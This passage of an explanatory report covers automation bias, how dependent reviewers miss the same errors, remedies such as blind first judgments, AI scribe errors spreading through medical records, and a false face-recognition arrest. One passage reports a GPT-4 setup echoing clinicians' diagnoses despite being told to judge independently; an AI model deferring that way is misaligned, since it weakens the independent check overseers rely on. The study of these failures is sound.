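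Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. A third experiment, with civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

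Selective adherence can let errors persist even when reviewers rarely defer to the system on average. Suppose reviewers overturn most wrong fraud flags but tend to believe those about a group they distrust. The overall overturn rate would look good, but the errors that survive review would fall mostly on that group. An agency would see this only if it broke down its overturn rates by group.

People can also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. In both, participants discounted correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. They followed incorrect advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in the two samples. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss what an AI leaves out.

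Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a January 2026 trial in real consultations, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test would miss a few copied errors among many ordinary notes.

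### Why AI-supported screening can still work

The best evidence for AI-assisted review comes from Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though the difference was not statistically significant.

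The Swedish result is consistent with the finding that wrong suggestions mislead even very experienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on cases where the advice was wrong, and made such cases common. The Swedish trial measured accuracy across everyone screened, using a real tool that was usually right. The Swedish radiologists also divided their work differently. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sorted the images by risk, and one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images while two read the high-risk ones. This saved hours on easy images and left more attention for suspicious ones.

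A made-up example shows how the two findings can both be true. Out of 100 cancers, the AI marks 85 and misses 15. Working alone, a radiologist finds 66 of the 85 and 8 of the 15, for a total of 74. With the AI, the radiologist finds 79 of the 85 but only 2 of the 15, because she now assumes an unmarked image is safe. The total rises to 81, so patients as a group are better off, but a woman whose cancer the AI missed is much less likely to have it found.

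The trial's main figures can't rule out a pattern like this one, but they suggest that any such loss was smaller than the gain, since cancers found between screenings did not increase. That overall result matters most to a hospital deciding whether to use AI. The 13 cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed are more relevant to how long errors last, because no one has a reason to look at those images again until the next screening or the first symptoms.

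### Three reviewers can be worse than two

Institutions often respond to a missed error by adding another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past three reviewers is

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first one missed, and the third misses 60% of what remains:

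0.20 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

Out of 10,000 errors, three dependent reviewers let 720 through, compared with 80 if they were independent. A fourth dependent reviewer would reduce the number only to about 430, which is still slightly more than the 400 that two independent reviewers would let through.

Deference is one source of this dependence. A supervisor who sees that a caseworker has already confirmed a flag has less reason to question it. But reviewers can also miss the same errors without deferring to each other, because some errors are harder to catch. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 errors are easy and 200 are hard, and that every reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 200 errors, or 20% overall. Three reviewers who never see each other's conclusions would together catch almost all the easy errors but miss about 102 of the hard ones.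 That is more than 10% of all the errors, worse than in the example with deference.

Dana's error is hard to spot for anyone who looks only at the two wage totals, because the totals do differ. Three officers looking at the same screen would probably all confirm the flag, but an officer who had the payslips would clear it. Giving a reviewer different evidence therefore makes a review more independent than adding reviewers who see the same evidence.

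A second AI is not necessarily an independent check either. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, one group submitted their own diagnoses along with the case to a customized version of GPT-4. The model was instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the clinician's view. In a sample of these cases, the model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen a clinician's answer.

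*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same problem across eight models and found that a clinician's reasoning can make later AI advice better or worse. An agency that wants a second model to audit a fraud finding should give that model the evidence but not the verdict, because telling it to ignore the verdict is evidently not enough.

### Testing the remedies

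All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but wrong advice still misled many of them. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

**Explanations.** An explanation should give the reviewer something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left in the errors GPT-4 had made.

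Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, 63% to 80% of those with the list, and 25% to 31% of those with no real explanation.

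The reasoning seems to have helped mostly in ways other than exposing wrong outputs. The model was right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave only a diagnosis), and radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow it when it was right. The list may have done harm by making the five options look complete. Explanations can thus improve decisions overall without helping reviewers catch wrong outputs, and a poor format can make decisions worse.

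In a **blind first judgment**, the reviewer records a view before seeing the machine's. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. In the study, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading AI advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

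When the advice was wrong, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it copied it completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw the advice first. They also answered correctly more often (53.5% compared with 37.3%). When the advice was right, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but the study was not large enough to show that judging first doesn't reduce accuracy in these cases.

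The trial by Everett and colleagues suggests that clinicians can do worse when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall and those who judged first scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so anything that made clinicians hold on to their own views was likely to lower their scores.

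A blind first judgment therefore makes most sense where a wrong output does serious damage and is hard to undo, such as a fraud finding or an arrest. It is also the only one of the four remedies that directly addresses dependence between checks. Screening programs can use a version of it at scale. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Images with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

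**Planted test errors.** Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A benefit agency could similarly add false flags to a caseworker's queue. The experiments above all used wrong outputs to measure automation bias, but none tested whether routinely planting errors would reduce it.

Planting errors is easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong flags in a month and its reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also overturn 90 wrong flags that the system produced, it probably produced about 150, and 60 got through. Without the test, the agency would know only about the 90. The estimate will be too low if planted flags are easier to spot than the system's own, which may well be the case because someone has to invent them. The agency must also remove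 every planted flag that a reviewer confirms, or the test will create embedded errors.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

Many laws still rely on human reviewers. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can try to avoid this rule by having someone click "confirm." European regulators say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular reviewer used that authority.

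In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. On this view, a legal duty of human review can do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system and letting an agency blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. Reviewers who see the same screen tend to miss the same errors, which supports part of the argument, because three such reviewers would pass for a strong safeguard under a law based on the number of reviewers.

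The researchers who ran the experiments generally want better human review and have not called for its removal. Dratsch proposed showing users the system's confidence in each output, teaching them how it reaches its results, and holding them accountable. The paper on the trial in Pakistan calls for robust safeguards to ensure human oversight. A defender can add that a reviewer who misses 60% of errors still stops the other 40%, provided that the reviewer does not wrongly overturn too many good outputs. That condition has become harder to meet. Spitzer and colleagues found that the language model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, whether or not they had its help.

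The EU's AI Act of 2024 reflects some of this criticism. It requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt police and border agencies where they consider this rule disproportionate. Separate verification is closer to what the evidence supports than having a second person sign off on the first person's decision, but two officers who compare the same pair of photographs can still make the same mistake.

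Accuracy is also not the only reason to involve a human reviewer. Australian law required discretion before a cancellation, which calls for judgment about the affected person's circumstances. Nobody had asked the officials who handled those cases to use that discretion, so they could not have prevented any of the unlawful cancellations by working more carefully.

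## How errors are copied through medical records and other systems

When a reviewer lets a wrong output through, it usually goes into a record that other people and programs use. Medical records are useful for tracing how the error spreads, because each copy leaves dated text that someone can compare with the original.

Suppose Ravi sees a GP about tiredness and mentions a brother with type 2 diabetes. The practice uses an *AI scribe*, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. The draft wrongly records Ravi as having diabetes. The GP is running late, checks only the treatment plan and signs, which makes the draft the official account of the visit.

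At Ravi's next appointment, another doctor copies the first note, rewrites the part about tiredness and leaves the medical history unchanged. A clerk sees diabetes in two notes and adds a diagnosis code, a standard label that computers can search for. When Ravi needs a knee operation, the practice's software fills in a referral letter from the coded diagnoses, and an AI tool at the hospital summarizes the letter for the surgeon. A screening program also searches for patients with the diabetes code and sends Ravi an appointment for an eye test.

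The diagnosis looks better supported at every step. The surgeon could find it in two notes, a code and a letter, but all four come from one remark about Ravi's brother.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, describe similar routes and add that missing information spreads too. If a note leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next doctor may not know that anyone discussed it. Because current evaluations concentrate on the first draft, they want researchers to follow errors from the visit into later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them. Their letter contains no data, and the studies so far mostly measure a single step of the process.

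### Why correcting the first note leaves the copies

Suppose Ravi reads the first note online and the GP corrects it.

| Where else the diagnosis appears | What the correction changes |
|---|---|
| Second doctor's note | Nothing, because it is a separate signed document |
| Diagnosis code | Nothing, until someone removes the code as well |
| Referral letter | Nothing, because the hospital keeps the version it received |
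| AI summary | Nothing, unless someone corrects the letter and runs the tool again |
| Screening list | Nothing at first; a program that searches the codes afresh each time will drop Ravi once the code is gone, but one that saved a list will not |

A program that looks up the original record each time passes on a correction as quickly as it passed on the error. A saved copy has to be corrected separately, by someone who knows it exists. A legal right to have a record amended may therefore not be enough for Ravi, who has no list of the places that hold copies.

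Copying can also undo a correction. If the next doctor starts from the second note instead of the first, the mistaken diabetes diagnosis reappears in Ravi's newest note with a new date and signature.

### The London patient

A case much like Ravi's happened in London. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He assumed the invitation was an administrative mistake. The next day, at a routine blood test he had already booked, a nurse asked about his diabetes. When he said he did not have it, they looked through his notes together and found AI-written summaries.

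The man had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary, from Anima Health's tool Annie, did not mention this. It listed chest pain, probably from coronary artery disease, and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City."

A member of staff noticed the mistake before filing the summary but, according to an NHS representative, corrected the text, got distracted and accidentally saved the original version to the record. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions seem right, since the staff member could not have saved the wrong version if the original summary had been accurate.

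The published account gives no date for the false entry, so nobody can calculate how long it lasted. The diabetes screening letter probably shortened that time, because it gave the patient and the nurse a reason to check the record. The false diagnosis of heart disease apparently prompted no letter, and without the diabetes letter it might have stayed in the record until a doctor treated him for it.

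### Alexander Reid

Errors spread through medical records long before generative AI. On 6 February 2004, a clinician recorded the height of 11-year-old Alexander Reid as 145 cm and his weight as 145 kg. As the BBC's *AstraZeneca Covid vaccine death linked to GP surgery error* reports, the weight was the wrong figure. The clinician may simply have typed the height twice. Body mass index, or BMI, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters:

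145 / (1.45 × 1.45) = 68.97.

A healthy adult's BMI is roughly 18 to 25, and Reid's had been 14.88 when he was nine.

The entry stayed in his record for 17 years. His GP practice moved its old data to a new computer system in April 2019. TPP (2024), the new system's supplier, told the coroner that its software accepts BMIs of up to 150 because a few patients do have a BMI near 69. A check against the boy's age or his previous measurement could have caught the mistake without rejecting those patients' BMIs.

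In early 2021, Reid was invited to have a COVID-19 vaccine before people his age were eligible. His family says he called the surgery to ask why, and that the person who answered did not know and told him to count himself lucky. He had his first dose of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 21 March. On 7 April, officials advised that people under 30 should start with a different vaccine because of rare blood clots, but that anyone who had already had a first dose should have the second. Reid had his second dose on 18 May and died of a vaccine-induced clot on 29 June, aged 28.

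The coroner concluded in *Alexander Reid* (Longstaff, 2024) that the false BMI had led a computer to class Reid as vulnerable, and that without it he "would not have died when he did." In its response, the doctors' association accepted that the error had informed the invitation, and added that nobody in 2004 could have predicted a pandemic in which a vaccination program would use that weight (BMA, 2024).

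NHS England (2024) doubted the coroner's account. Its national risk calculation would have ignored the 2004 figure, because it replaced any BMI more than five years old with 31, halfway between the lowest and highest values it allowed. However, local health bodies could make their own lists of vulnerable patients, and the coroner's expert and NHS England may have been describing different programs. The wrong weight certainly existed, but whether it contributed to the invitation is still disputed. NHS England's letter also gives the BMI as 69.87, which swaps two digits of the coroner's figure.

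Reid's mother says that in July 2021 a doctor at the surgery first mentioned a possible typing error. That makes the detection lag about 17 years and five months, the longest in any case described so far. The error had no known effect on Reid for nearly all of that time, so nobody had a reason to look for it. TPP lists later chances to catch it, including a request that GPs check every patient the computer had flagged as high risk.

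Similar mistakes are probably common. In *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care*, Jukaku and Lamba (2025) describe how a London practice invited patients with a recorded BMI above 35 to a weight program in 2021. Several were a normal weight and had been invited because of an old typing error in their records. Other patients probably missed an invitation because their recorded BMI was too low, and they would have received no letter to alert them to the error.

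### Copying by hand in intensive care

Doctors who write about the same patient every day often start from yesterday's note. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied 60,127 notes from one American intensive-care unit between 2017 and 2022. The hospital's software stores the source of each character, so they could measure copying precisely. Copied text grew from 42% to 56% of the text in notes written by residents (doctors in training), while text that residents typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%.

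One reviewer then compared the copied text in 173 notes by residents with test results, drug records and orders from the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Omissions made up 61% of the errors. In another 28%, the note contradicted what staff had done, for example by listing a drug as withheld when the patient was still receiving it. The remaining 11% were statements that were no longer true. One note described a patient as improving and coming off a heart drug, when the patient had since become worse and restarted it.

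The omission count may be too high. The reviewer looked only at the copied text, so a treatment that a doctor had typed in separately could have looked missing. The outdated statements are the clearest evidence of copying. They became more common as patients stayed longer and as notes contained more copied text, though both correlations were weak. The study did not follow individual errors from note to note, so it cannot show how many days they lasted.

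Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025), in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, interviewed 22 clinicians and students at the same institution. All said that copying could make notes less accurate, and some admitted forgetting to update what they had copied. One called the tools "a survival mechanism." They also pointed out that pasting a radiologist's report word for word avoids paraphrasing errors. A ban on copying would therefore remove some errors and create others.

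### What AI tools carry forward

An AI scribe can copy a speaker's mistake into the medical record. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five consultations as patient, doctor and interpreter. The interpreter's script contained 20 deliberate errors. One commercial scribe copied 11 of them (55%) into its notes, and another copied 12 (60%). Under a stricter definition of copying, the figures were 45% and 55%.

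Both scribes had access to the patient's original Spanish in the recording. One of them noted a child's wheezing that the interpreter had left out. But when a patient said that he did not hear well and the interpreter omitted it, the same scribe wrote that he had "no other hearing problems." A later doctor would wrongly assume that someone had asked the patient about other hearing problems. The scribes copied errors in translating the patient's words far more often (80% and 100%) than errors in translating the doctor's (30% and 20%). These rates come from only 20 errors and software from August 2025, so they matter less than the finding that a second source of information did not reliably prevent copying.

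An AI tool may then read a record that contains AI-written text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this with real records from 300 hospital admissions. One language model rewrote a passage in each record, then produced a second version with an added possible diagnosis that the record did not support. Another model summarized the hospital stay from each version, and the researchers counted how often the added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the second version.

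The added diagnosis reached the summary 24.6% of the time when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16.1% of the time when it rarely does. The summaries almost always described it as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as fact. That is better than what happened to the London patient, but a possible diagnosis can still lead to unnecessary tests. A clinician who checked 24 cases judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. Standard quality scores did not reflect the difference.

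These were fairly small models that the researchers could run on their own computers, and rates varied widely between them, so a hospital with a stronger model might see less copying. Even a low rate adds up, though. If five later summaries each had an independent 20% chance of repeating a false diagnosis, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67%.

The chances that each tool will repeat a wrong diagnosis are not really independent, as with human reviewers who see the same evidence. Once one summary repeats the diagnosis and staff file that summary, the next tool can find the diagnosis in two places.

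### How often AI scribes make errors

Published error rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, mainly because the studies count different things. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, give a rate of about 1–3% for modern scribes. One study they cite for it found invented content in 1.47% of the *sentences* in AI-written notes. If errors fell independently, a note of 20 sentences would contain at least one with probability

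1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ = 0.26.

A rate of 1.5% per sentence is thus compatible with an error in a quarter of all notes.

In a 2024 trial at a Californian health system, physicians rated 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, including one draft that listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it. The physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts.

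These were drafts, so the physicians could still correct them. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct names, doses and test details. But physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data. If serious errors were as common in those unchanged notes as in the rest, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the record with one. The true figure could be lower, because some physicians changed nothing after checking that nothing was wrong. It could also be higher, because a physician can edit one sentence and miss an error in another.

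A larger and more recent audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the reviewers did not refute. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Another note recorded a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible, an error that could keep a patient with a suspected heart attack from getting aspirin. Some errors, such as invented names, might not occur where the scribe can read the patient's file. Without invented names and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

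Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the reviewer's instructions. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the notes they rechecked contained an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians agreed with nearly all the confirmed errors they sampled, but they also thought every rejected one they saw was a real error. The headline figure is therefore probably too low by an ordinary clinician's standard. A buyer who compares two scribes using rates from different studies could easily choose the worse one.

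### Errors that patients noticed

After a doctor signs a note, the patient may be the next person able to recognize a mistake in it. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, includes several stories of patients who noticed errors that a health professional had missed. One patient recognized a false diagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare. The provider eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

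The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives more examples from the watchdog's warning, which newspapers reported in late August. A test result read "null demyelination," meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null," and the patient heard that they had the damage. Another note said a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

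The stories came from 44 people who chose to respond, so they cannot show how common such errors are. Healthwatch England also commissioned a representative poll of 4,039 adults. Nearly 90% of those with a recent appointment did not know of an AI scribe being used. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who do not know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes.

Records written by people also contain many errors. Healthwatch Brighton and Hove's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) reports that 23% of 1,800 adults surveyed had noticed mistakes or gaps in their records. In Healthwatch England's report of the same title (2025), 9% of those people said their record listed a condition they did not have. That is about 2% of the adults surveyed, and it excludes errors that people had not looked for or noticed.

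### The case for AI scribes

Defenders argue that scribes give doctors more time for their patients. An NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters found that direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% while appointments became 8.2% shorter. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) criticizes scribes but does not dispute these figures. A Dutch-language cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* spent about 30% less time on documentation, even though its scribe once recorded the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. Savings vary. Topaz and colleagues cite one study that found 2.6 minutes saved per appointment and another that found only 34 seconds saved per note.

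AI scribes may also record things that people leave out. Topaz and colleagues describe a study of home nursing in which about half of the problems that patients discussed with nurses were missing from the record. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes. The AI versions had a higher average quality score (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organized, but they scored slightly lower on accuracy.

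Other comparisons favor people. Fox and colleagues summarize a study in which 30 raters scored human notes above those of 11 AI scribes on every measure. They also summarize a scribe company's own study, which found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether AI scribes or people make more errors overall. AI scribes could be worth using even if they make somewhat more errors, provided that doctors spend some of the time they save on checking the notes, but none of these studies measured whether doctors do this.

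### When a record becomes training data

Developers train medical AI on old records, so an error in one patient's record can also affect other patients. A model trained to predict diabetes might be given the London patient's file, which wrongly describes a man in his twenties as diabetic. One wrong label among 100,000 would make almost no difference. Systematic errors are more serious because the model learns the pattern. If a scribe regularly recorded relatives' illnesses as the patient's own, a model trained on its notes would tend to overestimate the risk for people with sick relatives. Correcting the notes later would not change the model until someone retrained it.

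In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), He, Xiang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this process. They trained a language model on real radiology reports, had it write new reports, trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those, and repeated the cycle. By the fourth round, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. The generated reports were still worded confidently. Across the study, the rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%.

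Rare findings can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a finding appears in 1 of every 1,000 reports, and a model writes 1,000 reports for training the next one. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the later models in the chain have no example to learn from.

The radiology experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and included no human-written reports in the later rounds of training. Developers would not normally train a medical model that way. He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality largely preserved the variety, but generating more artificial reports did not. The danger is greater for a hospital that cannot tell which of its notes a person wrote.

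### Predictive policing and its feedback loop

The best-known example of records feeding back into a model is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. In this case the copied information can be true, unlike a false face match that one police force passes to another.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. Residents of each report 20 offenses a month, and an extra patrol finds 10 more wherever it goes. A clerk enters one false record for District A, so the first month's totals are 21 and 20. The software sends the patrol to whichever district has more records so far. Over the next 12 months, District A gains 30 records a month and District B gains 20, for totals of 381 and 260. Deleting the false record at that point only reduces 381 to 380, so the patrol stays in District A. An auditor would find that every remaining record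 describes a real offense.

The result depends on how the software assigns patrols. If it divided patrol time in proportion to past records, District A's share would drift back toward half, because the residents' reports would gradually outweigh the false entry. The loop would also break if the software ignored offenses that only the extra patrol found.

In a 2016 paper, Lum and Isaac applied a predictive-policing model to records from Oakland, California, and showed how it could lead to over-policing in minority neighborhoods, as *FairSense* (2025) recounts. PredPol, the company behind a widely used program of this kind, borrowed its mathematics from earthquake research. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a critic's explanation that the comparison fails because seismographs are everywhere and record an earthquake wherever it happens, while police are more likely to record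 a crime where they are already looking.

PredPol replied that its program used crimes reported by victims and left out arrests and drug offenses, which depend most on where officers go. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, two of whom helped found the company, published a randomized trial from Los Angeles in 2018. The racial and ethnic makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the program's maps and days when they followed maps drawn by human analysts. This is good evidence that the program was no worse than the analysts in the short run. The trial did not test for a feedback loop, which would take longer to develop and could affect the analysts' maps too.

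Later simulations partly support the criticism. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on data from Baltimore. Racial disparities in police attention grew over time in most scenarios, but they sometimes shrank when reported crime shifted to other neighborhoods. The systems also responded differently to the same feedback.

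## From a false face match to months in jail

Unlike predictive policing, which sends officers to places, face recognition points them to a particular person. A false match can put that person in jail before anyone checks the match against other evidence.

### How a face search works

An investigator starts with a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for every photo in a database, and ranks the photos by similarity. The database may hold mugshots, driver's license photos or pictures from social media. The ACLU (2026), an American civil liberties organization, points out in a letter to a Maryland police chief that a search can return hundreds of candidates. At most one of them is the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, but the list can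 look much the same as it would if the culprit were there.

Suppose the database holds 10 million people and one innocent person in a million resembles the probe closely enough to make the list. The search then returns about 10 innocent look-alikes. If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database, and the software has a 90% chance of finding him if he is, the list contains 0.45 culprits on average. A candidate picked at random from the list is the culprit only about 4% of the time (0.45 out of 10.45). The top candidate is much more likely to be the culprit than a random one, but when the culprit isn't in the database, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks a lot like him.

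In US government tests, the best programs find the right person in a set of millions of mugshots more than 99% of the time, provided that the person is in the set and both photos are clear. Blur, shadow and awkward camera angles reduce accuracy. The ACLU cites government tests from several years ago in which false matches were up to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces, though programs differed widely.

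### How a lead becomes a warrant

To arrest someone, American police need *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that this person committed the crime. Police guidance has long described a face match as a lead that falls short of probable cause. To get from one to the other, officers have often had a person look at the photos.

Sometimes the human reviewer is the investigating officer, who compares the candidate's photo with the probe image and decides that they show the same person. Automation bias may affect the decision, but the comparison would be weak evidence even without it, because the software had already picked the candidate out of millions for looking like the person in the probe image.

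In other cases, police put the candidate's photo in a lineup with five "fillers" and show it to a witness. The fillers usually look less like the culprit, because no program searched millions of faces to find them. Suppose police think there is a 10% chance the candidate is guilty, and a witness picks a guilty candidate 70% of the time. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who always picks someone would choose an innocent candidate about 17% of the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt from 10% to 32%. If the witness would choose an innocent candidate who looks like the culprit 60% of the time, a pick would raise the chance of guilt only to 11%, though the witness may sound just as sure.

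A federal court recognized this problem in a lawsuit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after such a lineup.

The officer then describes the evidence in a sworn application to a judge. If the application doesn't mention the face recognition software, the judge has no reason to ask how many other faces the search returned. The ACLU of Ohio describes a Cleveland murder case in which a search produced "multiple photos of multiple people." Police focused on one of them, a man named Tolbert, and did not mention the software when they asked for a warrant to search his home. According to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, police found a gun there that they said was the murder weapon. The trial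 judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, and prosecutors appealed. So failing to mention the software can also damage a case against someone who may be guilty.

Once a judge signs an arrest warrant, police in other states can act on it. A court in the state where the arrest is made generally checks that the papers are in order and that the prisoner is the person named in them, but it does not decide whether the prisoner's alibi is true. The prisoner can contest the transfer or waive the right to do so, and then waits for officers from the state that issued the warrant.

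### One match, three counties

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator for SunTrust, one of the banks, sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the image through face recognition software and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

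On 3 March 2020, the bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that the software had returned Williams as a possible match. The memo omitted who had run the search, which image they had used and how many other people it had returned. In an email on 20 April, one detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that the police would need "a separate verification." The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out.

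A second detective applied for the charges. He wrote that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect" and that he had confirmed this by comparing the bank's images with her old arrest photos. He mentioned a 2017 arrest for writing bad checks but not the software. Police in the other two counties learned even less. The bank's investigator told them that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County. Suspicion in the first county became evidence in the other two, much as Ravi's second medical note seemed to confirm the first.

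The match sat in police files for more than 15 months before it affected Williams. On 23 June 2021, she was with her daughter, who was delivering food to a military base in Oklahoma, when an identity check at the gate turned up the warrant. She spent about three weeks in a local jail before an officer flew her to Maryland. Her children found a lawyer, who prepared witnesses to testify that she had spent Christmas 2019 in Oklahoma. Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their case on 14 October.

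Williams stayed in jail because the other two counties had also charged her based on the same match. Officers moved her to a jail in Prince George's County, where she remained until prosecutors dropped the Anne Arundel case on 13 December and the Prince George's case on 17 December. She spent 177 days in jail, including 64 after the first county dropped its case.

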